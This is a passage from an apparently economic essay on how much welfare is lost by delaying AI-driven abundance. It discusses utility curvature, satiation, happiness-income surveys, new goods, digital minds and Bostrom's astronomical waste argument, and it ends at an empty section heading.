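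Small risks can add up in the same way. If people would pay 2 percent of consumption to remove each of many small risks, and removing each costs 1.5 percent, Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should remove 17 of them at η = 2 and only 6 at η = 4. With log utility, society can judge each project by its own benefits and costs.

Their framework also covers good surprises, which are more relevant to abundance. Suppose people in the simplest example expect to consume 100 at the later date instead of 1. Halving that would still leave them with 50, and at η = 2 they would give up only about 1 percent of their consumption to prevent the loss, down from 33 percent. With log utility they would give up 29 percent in either case. So if η is well above 1, the prospect of abundance makes it much less important to protect future people from purely economic losses.

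The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on the consumption of survivors, so counting only lost consumption would leave out most of the harm. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extended their model to include deaths. They value a life using estimates of the value of a statistical life, which typically range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of consumption, permanently, to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the background risk of economic disasters.

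As people get richer, they would give up a larger share of their consumption to prevent deaths. If a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, permanently losing 1 percent of the population is as bad, at η = 2, as permanently cutting everyone's consumption by about 6 percent. For people a hundred times richer, the same loss of life would be as bad as a cut of 87 percent. In this calculation, a year of their lives is only slightly better than a year of ours (6.99 against 6). Most of the increase arises because people that rich could lose most of their consumption with little loss of welfare.

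### Whose consumption is cut

The same effect complicates any attempt to put delay on Lucas's scale. Suppose that a hundredfold abundance could begin now and last for ever, or begin a year late. One can ask what permanent cut k in abundant consumption would be as bad as the delay. The delay loses u(X) − u(1) once. The cut loses u(X) − u((1 − k)X) in every year, which adds up to 1/ρ times that amount at a discount rate of ρ. The two are equally bad when

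u(X) − u((1 − k)X) = ρ × (u(X) − u(1))

and the solution is

1 − k = (1 + ρ(X^(η−1) − 1))^(−1/(η−1)), for η other than 1

1 − k = X^(−ρ), for η = 1

With X = 100, ρ = 1 percent and η = 2, the bracket is 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.99, so k is about 50 percent. People would accept a permanent reduction of about half in the level of abundance to avoid waiting one year for it.

One can instead take the permanent cut from people who go on living at today's standard, and ask how much they would have to lose for the total harm to be the same. The answers are very different:

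| η | Permanent cut from abundant consumption | Permanent cut from consumption at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.5% |

As η rises, the loss from delay equals a much larger percentage of abundant consumption. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a high η makes delay less harmful, because both columns measure the same loss of utility, which is 0.99 at η = 2. The percentage in the middle column is large because extra consumption adds so little utility when people are rich that they must lose a huge share of it to match even a modest loss of utility. At η = 2, cutting a rich person's consumption from 100 to 50 lowers yearly utility by 0.01, as much as cutting someone's consumption from 1 to roughly 0.99.

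The contrast between fluctuations and growth also explains the reversal. For people already living in abundance, a year at today's standard would be a disaster in which consumption fell by 99 percent, and a high η makes disasters much worse. People today would only be missing a windfall, which a high η makes less valuable. Log utility gives the same percentage from both perspectives because a 1 percent cut then reduces utility by the same amount at every income.

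The forecast size of the increase in consumption matters much more when the cut is measured from abundant consumption than when it is measured from today's level. At η = 2, the cut from abundant consumption is 8 percent for a tenfold increase, 50 percent for a hundredfold increase and 91 percent for a thousandfold increase. The cut from today's level is close to 1 percent in all three cases.

Comparisons with recessions and disasters should use today's consumption, because Lucas and Barro measured welfare costs at ordinary incomes. Comparing the 50 percent with Barro's 20 percent would wrongly suggest that a year's delay is worse than all the wars and depressions that may occur in the future. Measured against today's consumption, the welfare cost of a year's delay at η = 2 is about ten times that of ordinary fluctuations by Lucas's formula, and a twentieth of Barro's figure for disasters.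 Barro's figure comes from a different utility function, and the comparison also depends on discounting. With ρ at 5 percent, a year's delay would be equivalent to a permanent cut of nearly 5 percent of today's consumption instead of 1 percent.

Today's consumption is also the right base when people now alive would pay to speed up the arrival of abundance, for instance through taxes that fund research. At η = 2, they should give up at most about half of one year's consumption to have it arrive a year sooner.

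Abundant consumption is the right baseline for comparing a delay with a permanently poorer abundance. Suppose developers could make AI equally safe either by waiting a year, or by starting on time and spending part of all later output on monitoring and secure computing. At η = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, a planner should prefer the permanent expense if it takes less than half of what the rich economy would otherwise consume. At η = 3, the limit is 90 percent. When marginal utility falls steeply, waiting reduces welfare little compared with present sacrifices, but paying for safety out of abundance reduces it even less. To be worthwhile, waiting would then have to provide something that money can't buy later, such as time to solve a safety problem before anyone builds the dangerous system.

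The limit depends heavily on time preference. A planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would accept a permanent expense of only 9 percent at η = 2, because the expense lasts forever and the delay lasts a year. With no time preference, any permanent expense would eventually outweigh the lost year.

When the choice is between delay and lives, as in Jones's calculations of how much extinction risk is worth taking, a planner can compare the two losses directly in utility and needs neither base.

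## Satiation and the upper limit on utility

A year's delay can lose at most 1/(η − 1) years of consumption only because utility has an upper limit when η is greater than 1. Falling marginal utility alone doesn't create that limit. "Extra money matters less to the rich" and "the rich already have enough" have very different implications for the loss from delay, though people often treat them as the same claim.

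### Falling, bounded and satiated utility

The gain from abundance is the area under the marginal utility curve between today's consumption and the new level. With log utility, marginal utility at consumption c is 1/c, which falls towards zero, but the area grows without limit as consumption rises. Each gain worth one more year of present consumption requires multiplying consumption by about 2.7. Ten such gains require a very large but finite increase, about 22,000-fold.

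When η is greater than 1, marginal utility falls fast enough to keep the total area finite, so utility approaches its ceiling but never reaches it. Satiation is a stronger claim. It means that above some finite level, call it S, more consumption adds nothing at all. In the simplest version, marginal utility falls in a straight line from 1 at today's consumption to zero at S:

u′(c) = (S − c) / (S − 1) for c between 1 and S

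u′(c) = 0 for c above S

The area is a triangle, so delaying any leap that reaches S by a year loses the equivalent of (S − 1)/2 years of present consumption. If people would have enough at three times today's consumption, the loss is one year of present consumption. If they would have enough only at a hundred times, it is 49.5 years, more than ten times the loss under log utility. Satiation therefore keeps the loss from delay small only if people reach it at a low multiple of today's consumption.

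Satiation in particular goods is an even weaker claim. Jones's example of the fourth flat-screen television shows that people can have enough televisions, but they can spend the money on something else. Suppose each extra unit of consumption fully satisfies one new want, and these wants add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to utility. Total utility then grows without limit, much as log utility does, even though each want can be satisfied. If the wants instead add 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total never passes about 1.64. The television example is consistent with both cases. Whether utility has an upper limit depends on how much each further want adds, including wants for products nobody has invented yet.

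| Loss from a year's delay, in years of present consumption | Upper limit on utility | X = 10 | X = 100 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | none | 2.3 | 4.6 | no limit |
| η = 2 | yes, never reached | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Satiation at 3 times present consumption | yes, reached | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Satiation at 10 times present consumption | yes, reached | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Satiable wants worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 … | none | 2.8 | 5.2 | no limit |
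| Satiable wants worth 1, 1/4, 1/9 … | yes, never reached | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

### Ramsey's Bliss

The idea of a ceiling on utility is nearly a century old in economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called the highest rate of enjoyment a community could obtain "Bliss". A community might reach Bliss with finite capital, either because more capital would no longer raise income or leisure, or because people had no use for more of either. It might also approach Bliss forever without reaching it. Bliss therefore covers both satiation and bounded utility.

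Ramsey dismissed the possibility that enjoyment rises without limit, arguing that economic causes alone could produce only a finite rate of enjoyment. He offered no evidence for this, but his method depended on it. He thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyment, so he was adding up utility over an endless future. A ceiling, which he called Bliss, let him add up each year's shortfall from it instead, and that sum can be finite.

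Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved each year, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal Bliss minus the present rate of utility. John Maynard Keynes showed him a shortcut for deriving it. If a nation that saves £z a year saves £1 less, it falls behind by 1/z of a year, so it spends that much less time at Bliss and that much more at its present standard. Ord's formula for the value of advancing progress uses the same accounting, with Bliss as the final level. As Ramsey noted, the shortcut fails once the planner discounts the future.

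To illustrate the rule, Ramsey made up a utility scale for family incomes. An income of £500 a year scores 5, £1,000 scores 6, £2,000 scores 7, and £5,000 scores 8, which is Bliss. A family on £500 loses 3 points for each year's delay in reaching Bliss, worth roughly a year and a half of its income at the marginal utility the scale implies. Between £500 and £2,000 every doubling adds one point, as in log utility, so the scale has a ceiling only because he ended it at £5,000.

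Ramsey favored heavy saving even though he assumed that utility has an upper limit, which he called Bliss. Under his rule, a family with an income of £500 would save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Every year short of Bliss is a loss, and without discounting, large sacrifices now are worthwhile if they reduce the number of those years. He also acknowledged that future inventions might raise the level of Bliss, which would make the loss from each year's delay larger.

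The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* suggests replacing Ramsey's "enjoyment" with the broader notion of well-being, which includes whatever makes a life flourish. That makes his premise of an upper limit harder to assess, because a limit on the pleasure that goods can provide is easier to believe in than a limit on how well a life can go.

### Keynes and the needs that growth can't meet

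Keynes was working on a similar idea in 1928, the year of Ramsey's paper, when he gave a talk that became his essay on future living standards. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. By then humanity would have solved its economic problem, or nearly so, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would satisfy what was left of the urge to work. Keynes wrote of "economic bliss", but he viewed the age of leisure with dread because people had trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy.

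Keynes divided needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever others have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs makes them superior to others. He thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

Keynes considered absolute needs satisfied once people prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes. This is weaker than satiation in the strict sense, because someone may turn down an extra hour's work when a free evening is worth more to them than the pay, even though the pay would still buy something useful. If machines did the work, people could consume more without giving up their evenings, and those who had enough in Keynes's sense might still gladly do so.

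The fifteen-hour week hasn't arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since then. That could explain why ordinary workers didn't gain more leisure, but it doesn't explain why well-off people kept working so much. They may have done so to satisfy relative needs.

A simple formula shows what relative needs do to the value of growth. Let C be average consumption in society, and let w be the weight that people put on how they compare with others:

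u = (1 − w) × ln c + w × ln(c / C)

If one person alone becomes a hundred times richer, that person gains 4.6 units of utility, as with ordinary log utility. If everyone does, the second term doesn't change, because nobody moves ahead of anyone else, and with w at one half each person gains only 2.3. Someone whose consumption stays the same while everyone else's rises a hundredfold loses 2.3, so very unequal abundance could make the people it leaves out feel worse off.

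Status competition makes delay less harmful only relative to things that don't depend on rank, such as being alive. If a year of life is worth six years of a person's own consumption, a year's delay of shared abundance is then as bad as losing under five months of life per person, instead of nine. Compared with a tax that everyone pays, the delay is as bad as before, because such a tax also leaves everyone's rank unchanged.

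The size of w is disputed. Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985), in *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, pointed out that reported happiness in the United States hadn't risen since the Second World War, although real incomes had grown dramatically. This was true even of the poorest quarter of the population, who had presumably not reached satiation, so Diener and his colleagues thought relative income was a more plausible explanation than satiation. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. People with higher incomes than their neighbours reported more positive emotion, but people in richer counties did not. Higher absolute income was associated with less negative emotion, so shared growth may do more to relieve distress than to add pleasure.

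### Income and reported well-being

Surveys test satiation more directly, because they ask people at different incomes how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. The best-known claim of a limit comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), which used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. People's ratings of their lives rose steadily with income, but their emotional well-being stopped rising at a household income of around $75,000, which is only the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000. The survey measured emotional well-being with yes-or-no questions about feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, worry and sadness.

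In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) compared 155 countries with over 95 percent of the world's population and concluded that "if there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it." Earlier writers had claimed that income stopped mattering somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a head. Stevenson and Wolfers found that a doubling of GDP per person was associated with a rise in life ratings of about 0.17 standard deviations in countries below $15,000 and about 0.47 in countries above it, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within a country. Some smaller surveys were too noisy to rule out no relationship among rich countries. Life ratings also rose with income roughly as steeply between countries as between people in the same country, which is hard to explain if people care only about their rank among compatriots.

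Jebb and colleagues also analysed worldwide Gallup data, in 2018, but reached a different answer. They found that emotional well-being levelled off at about $75,000 and people's evaluations of their lives also levelled off, at a higher income.

Yes-or-no questions may have produced the plateaus in emotional well-being. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) reports that over 70 percent of responses from the poorest people in both studies were already at the highest level of positive feeling, as were well over 80 percent at upper incomes, so richer people had little room to report feeling better.

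Killingsworth avoided this problem by asking 33,391 employed American adults, at random moments on their phones, how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Only 5.5 percent of the 1.7 million answers were at the top of the scale. Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. The participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

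Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to resolve the disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalysed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, whose happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. They suggested that money may not relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

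Even this limited plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, a flattening curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If happiness does level off among the unhappiest, it may do so only above $200,000, where observations are few.

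Other researchers find no link between income and daily happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists such results from the American Time Use Survey and a long-running German survey. By contrast, *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that a given percentage rise in income improves people's evaluation of their lives most at about $665 a year, and less at higher incomes, though the gain never falls to zero. "Indefinitely" is too strong, since gains can stay positive forever and still add up to a finite total.

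*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) is the newest study and goes furthest up the income scale. It compared 33,269 Americans with 2,129 millionaires and with the 49 people from the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans whom Diener and colleagues had surveyed in the 1980s. Life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The wealthy were significantly more satisfied than people who earned over $500,000 a year. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes, although the proportional difference in money was also far larger.

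### What the surveys can show about a hundredfold leap

Very few of these people are close to a hundred times as rich as an average American. Consumption is about $40,000 a person, so a hundredfold increase would mean $4 million a year for everyone. Going from a household income of $80,000 to $500,000 is only about a sixfold increase. The millionaires in the 2024 study had assets of $3 million to $7.9 million, according to CBS News. At a 5 percent return, those assets would yield $150,000 to $395,000 a year, less than the top earners in the main sample received.

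Diener and colleagues estimated that most of the 49 people from the *Forbes* list had incomes over $10 million, about 280 times the $36,000 average in a comparison group from the same areas. On a scale from 0 to 6, the rich rated their satisfaction with life at 4.77 on average, and the comparison group at 3.70. But only about half of the rich people the researchers contacted replied, and those who did were 20 years older on average than the comparison group. More importantly, two averages can show that satisfaction rises but not the shape of the curve between them, so utility with η = 2 could fit them as well as log utility could. The 49 were also among the richest people in the country, a position that universal abundance couldn't give everyone.

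All the studies compare different people at one time, so they can't establish that money caused the differences in happiness. The following estimate assumes that it did. In the phone data, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. If that logarithmic line continued, a hundredfold rise in income would add about eight points. For someone who scores 70 and would consider a life at zero no better than being dead, a year without those eight points is as bad as losing about six weeks of life, compared with the earlier estimate of nine months for log utility. The difference suggests that a year of life may be worth much more than six years of consumption, although nobody knows where on the scale a life stops being worth living.

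A scale with a maximum score also can't settle whether utility has a ceiling. The maximum itself wouldn't matter in practice, because a person who scores 70 and gains at this rate would have to become about twenty million times richer to reach 100. The harder problem is knowing how much well-being each step on the scale represents. Suppose people's answers rise by one step with every doubling of income. If every step is an equal improvement in well-being, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. If each step is worth half as much as the one below it, the same answers imply η = 2, and utility has a ceiling. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that inferring diminishing returns from their data requires an assumption of this kind.

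Surveys are better at detecting satiation. If richer people consistently give higher answers, and the answers mean what they appear to mean, richer people are better off, whatever the size of each step on the scale. The evidence therefore counts against satiation at ordinary American incomes, at least for most people, but does little to show whether utility is bounded. Even if answers stopped rising as incomes grew, the result would be ambiguous, because the Gallup question asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top is the best possible life for them, and people who grow up amid abundance might imagine a better life at the top than people do now.

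### The view that enough is enough

Some economists have concluded that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this post-growth view to AI. They argue that once people's needs are met, more income doesn't significantly improve well-being, and that developing advanced AI in an economy built around endless growth increases the dangers to society, the environment and human survival. They recommend satisficing, which means aiming for a level that is good enough and stopping there, instead of optimising. They would use resource caps to keep efficiency gains from increasing production.

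If they are right about income, the consumption lost by delaying AI-driven abundance would barely reduce the welfare of people in rich countries. The loss would fall on people whose needs are still unmet, and O'Neill and colleagues estimate that there are billions of them.

The surveys offer little support for a strict version of this claim. Stevenson and Wolfers looked for a point at which basic needs are met and income stops mattering, and didn't find one. Killingsworth sees the continued rise in happiness with income as evidence against the worry that people are chasing the wrong things or that the economy isn't delivering what they want. O'Neill and colleagues could still oppose growth on environmental grounds, since they doubt that economies can grow without using more energy and materials.

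The evidence better supports a more modest version of the post-growth claim, that extra income may always help but still matter less than many other things in life. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on daily emotions as a weekend, and less than a third the effect of a headache.

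## Whether new goods, new minds and more people escape diminishing returns

The calculations so far use a fixed utility curve, which treats abundance as more of the things people already buy. AI might instead bring things that nobody can buy today at any price. If these new goods raise the curve, a year's delay could lose far more than 1/(η − 1) years of consumption, even when η is well above 1.

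### Unlimited horses

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, that consumes only horses. Each additional horse adds less utility than the last, and total utility approaches a ceiling. An economist living there would conclude that utility is bounded.

His other premise is that a middle-class American today is better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If a single quantity called consumption determined utility in both societies, the American's consumption would have to be more than infinite, which is impossible. So no such quantity exists, and the economist of the Horde had found only the limit on utility from horses. Each set of goods has its own limit, and adding new goods can raise that limit.

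Trammell compares a modern American with a middle-class member of Genghis Khan's Horde, and multiplies the whole Horde's horses equally so that this man stays in the middle. If he alone had a million horses, he would feel like Genghis Khan because he had more than everyone else. Trammell still thinks the modern American is better off, though he offers this as an intuition.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, gives the real case of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. He died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. He could not have bought them at any price, because they did not yet exist. Antibiotics mostly lengthen life, though, so his death is weaker evidence that new goods make each year of life better.

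### A ceiling that rises

Let N stand for the range of products, with N = 1 today, and suppose people spread their consumption evenly over the range. Each part of the range gets c/N, and total utility is

N × u(c/N)

When η is greater than 1, the ceiling is N × ū, so doubling the range of goods doubles the ceiling. The gain also depends on how much of the value of being alive comes from goods, since a wider range of goods doesn't multiply other sources of value, such as friendship. The table uses η = 2, a hundredfold rise in consumption, and a year of life worth six years of consumption.

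| Range of products in abundance | Loss from a year's delay if goods supply all of life's value | If they supply half | If they supply a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 percent wider | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Twice as wide | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten times as wide | 63 | 36 | 18 |

The losses are again in years of present consumption. For comparison, log utility with a fixed set of goods gives a loss of 4.6 years. A much wider range of products can therefore matter more than the choice between η = 1 and η = 2.

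In the formula, products are complements, which here means that no amount of the old ones can make up for a missing new one. Trammell concedes that many new products aren't like that. A loaf of bread twice the usual size, for example, adds nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. In growth models with an expanding variety of goods, products are usually substitutes instead, so enough of the old ones could match any new one. N should count only products different enough to raise the ceiling, and nobody knows how fast that number grows.

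### Two values of η

New products also affect the evidence about η. The ordinary formula for the return on saving, ρ + ηg, assumes a fixed range of products. If the range grows at a rate n, marginal utility falls more slowly, because people spread their extra consumption over more products. The required return becomes

r = ρ + η(g − n)

With a return of 5 percent, growth of 2 percent and a ρ of 1 percent, the ordinary formula gives an η of 2. If the product range grows by 1 percent a year, the same figures imply an η of 4 at any one date. This could help explain why people seem to dislike risk so much more than waiting. If the product range grew more than three quarters as fast as consumption, Barro's risk aversion of 4 would be compatible with a value below 1 for shifting consumption over time.

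Neither value alone gives the right loss from delay. The value at one date applies to a sudden increase in existing goods. The lower value, inferred from saving, shows how much an extra dollar will be worth later, but it omits the utility that new products add for people who spend no more than before. In the table's last row, marginal utility falls exactly as it would under log utility, yet the loss is 18 to 63 years of consumption instead of 4.6. Trammell argues more generally, in a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that growth models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth.

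Trammell acknowledges that the saving evidence has other explanations. People may expect to develop expensive habits, or to need more money to keep up with their neighbours. Either would keep a future dollar valuable without making anyone much happier. So even a large gap between the two values of η wouldn't show that new goods had raised the ceiling.

### What price indices miss

Many economists treat new goods as a problem with measuring inflation. If statisticians overstate inflation by ignoring the value of smartphones, they also understate growth in real consumption, and a better price index should fix both errors. One method estimates how much income people would need, without the new product, to be as well off as they are with it. Trammell replies that for some products no such income exists. For example, someone who could otherwise buy only horses might prefer an ordinary income with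 a smartphone to an infinite income without one.

Even for modest products, the estimated gain depends on the assumed utility curve. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2019) used shop data on frozen juice to estimate the gains from new juices. The gains were about five times as large with a standard curve that implies buyers would pay an unlimited price for the first unit as with a quadratic curve. In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, Romer (1993) thought economists had neglected new goods partly because the mathematics is hard and partly because people resist the idea that the world as they know it came from a long series of chance outcomes.

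In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) traces the problem to the way statisticians add goods together. They average the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of spending. This works well if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people would divide their budget in the same proportions at any income. Higher real consumption then always means that people are better off, and the order in which goods grow doesn't matter. But actual preferences aren't homothetic. Elon Musk, for example, spends a much smaller share of his money on basic calories than a starving person does.

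If preferences are not homothetic, a better world can have a lower GDP. In one of Trammell's examples, people at first consume only food, and food output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, but spending shifts towards the quartets and measured growth eventually falls to 1 percent.

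He also constructs an economy in which every good eventually becomes free. By then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so measured growth stays constant. In each period of this example, utility rises by the same amount and measured output multiplies by the same factor, so utility follows the logarithm of output. Total utility has no ceiling, although the utility from each good has one.

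A forecast that AI will make people a hundred times richer is therefore incomplete without an account of what they would buy. Trammell expects AI to transform the economy, but he sees about a 50% chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. Slow measured growth wouldn't prove that delay had done little harm, and explosive growth could consist mostly of things people already have enough of.

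### Evidence from the price of safety

Trammell and Jones try to measure the gain from new goods without listing them. Their method starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the lifetime utility a person would lose by dying, divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Nobody can observe marginal utility, but people's saving reveals how fast it falls. This gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

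In preliminary slides, the value of an American life rises by 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, while the marginal utility of a dollar falls by 3.7 percent a year. Lifetime utility therefore grows by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly sevenfold over the period. In the paper's abstract, the rise is more than fivefold, compared with roughly a doubling under conventional methods. Its authors think new and better goods may explain the difference.

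The estimate is fragile, since an interest rate four percentage points above that on Treasury bills would turn the gain since 1940 into a loss of more than half. The slides also place all of the gain before 1980. Lifetime utility then falls by 0.5 percent a year until 2024, even though the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone arrived during that period. Either these products did surprisingly little for people or the method is missing something. According to Faster, Please!, Trammell and Jones also allow that people may have become more averse to death for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven.

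### Time, adaptation and replacement

New goods compete for the same waking hours. Adding up the utility of separate products works for a painkiller or a warm house, which people enjoy while doing something else. But a new film or game replaces whatever they would have done that evening, so the gain is only the difference in utility between the two. In the table's most optimistic case, with ten times the product range, a year is worth 69 years of present consumption instead of 6. A year would still have the same number of hours, so each hour would have to be more than eleven times as good as an hour today.

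People also get used to what they have. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the delight people take in repeated pleasures or lasting good conditions. Novelty can partly relieve boredom, but it does less for someone who has stopped noticing that life is comfortable. Reported happiness in postwar America stayed flat while television and air travel reached ordinary households. This fits the worry, although people may also have raised the standards by which they judged their lives.

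Other new products mainly replace old ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel observe in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* that access to large numbers of obscure existing recordings may add little, because one recording is a fair substitute for another. Their main subject is new recordings whose quality nobody can predict, which may add more. In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell gives the example of Amazon, whose founder became a multibillionaire although shoppers might have been almost as well off at Walmart.

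In Trammell's formula, each addition to the range of goods is as valuable as the last, but total utility may still level off if later inventions meet less important wants. It would be hard for new inventions to matter as much as antibiotics and anaesthetics did. The horse argument shows that today's apparent ceiling may not be final, but not how far AI would raise it.

### Minds that gain more from resources

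Some of these limits belong to human minds, and technology might change them. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds, which are conscious minds that run on computers. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need few resources, have wants that are easy to satisfy, or enjoy pleasures that don't fade or that are more intense than any human can feel. They suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal offers a comparable gain. An engineer designing a mind could ignore that asymmetry.

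Speed is the clearest case of escape from diminishing returns. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Twice the computing hardware would then buy nearly twice as many years of experience in each calendar year, until costs rose near the limits of the technology. Suppose a hundredfold rise in resources let someone live a hundred subjective years, at today's standard, in every calendar year. If each of those years is worth six years of present consumption, a year's delay loses

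99 × 6 = 594

years of present consumption, compared with 0.99 for a hundredfold rise in ordinary consumption at η = 2. The value of η doesn't matter here, because nobody gets richer per year of experience.

People alive today could receive this gain only if they could become digital minds and remain the same people. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to the human mind risk destroying personal identity. They also assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, which some philosophers dispute. If only newly created minds could benefit, the welfare lost through delay depends on whether we should count the well-being of those who don't yet exist.

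Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise relies on diminishing returns for humans. They suggest that giving 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans might be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything. If keeping everything would make each human a million times richer, a 0.01 percent share would make them a hundred times richer. At η = 2, that gives them 99 percent of the possible gain. Under log utility it gives them only a third, and they would reach 90 percent only if keeping everything made them about 10⁴⁰ times richer. The compromise is therefore much easier to accept if human utility has a ceiling.

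### More people instead of richer people

Resources can also support more people. If they increase a hundredfold and the population grows a hundredfold at today's standard of living, total utility also grows a hundredfold. Delaying that by a year again loses 594 years of present consumption for each person alive today. Diminishing marginal utility still applies to each person, but it doesn't reduce the total gain because nobody gets richer.

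A planner who maximises total utility would go further. If extra people use up only what they consume, the planner would divide a fixed stock of resources among more people until a year of life was worth one year of consumption. With a year of life worth six years of consumption today, consumption per person would fall from $40,000 to about $11,000 if η is 2, and to about $270 under log utility. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the planner's goal.

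Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in 2003, under the name "astronomical waste". While humanity stays on Earth, stars burn energy that could have supported people. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay forgoes roughly that many lives. His more cautious version assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and each second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives.

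These are losses only if possible people count. If settlement starts a second late, nobody now alive loses those trillions of lives, because the people who would have lived them never exist. On a person-affecting view, morality concerns only those who exist or will exist anyway, so we have no duty to create happy people. Delay is then bad only because of what existing people lose, however many people could have existed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, and most people would reject that. A milder version gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else.

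Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts all those possible lives should put safety before speed. The resources will last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them, whereas extinction loses them all. He calculated that a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent failure, would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about one in a billion. If delay raised the risk instead, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, the same reasoning would favour going faster.

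The argument requires a very low rate of pure time preference. At a ρ of 1 percent, 10³⁸ lives lived ten thousand years from now would together count for less than one life today, and settling a supercluster would take far longer than ten thousand years.

The person-affecting view gives speed a higher priority, although Bostrom thought extinction would still be a major disaster on that view because it would cut short every existing life. How much people now alive would gain from faster progress depends partly on whether they live long enough to enjoy it and partly on what they could do with the resources. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates didn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but thought future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, such as by greatly expanding people's mental capacities.

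## Estimates of how fast marginal utility falls

If AI made people a hundred times richer, delaying it by a year would lose 4.6 years of present consumption at η = 1 and about one year at η = 2. Economists infer η from how people save, insure themselves, work and answer surveys, and each inference depends on a theory of why people behave as they do. Most methods put η between 1 and 2, but one gives an estimate below 0.6 and another gives one above 40. Selective publication of results has also distorted some of the averages.

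### Saving and interest rates

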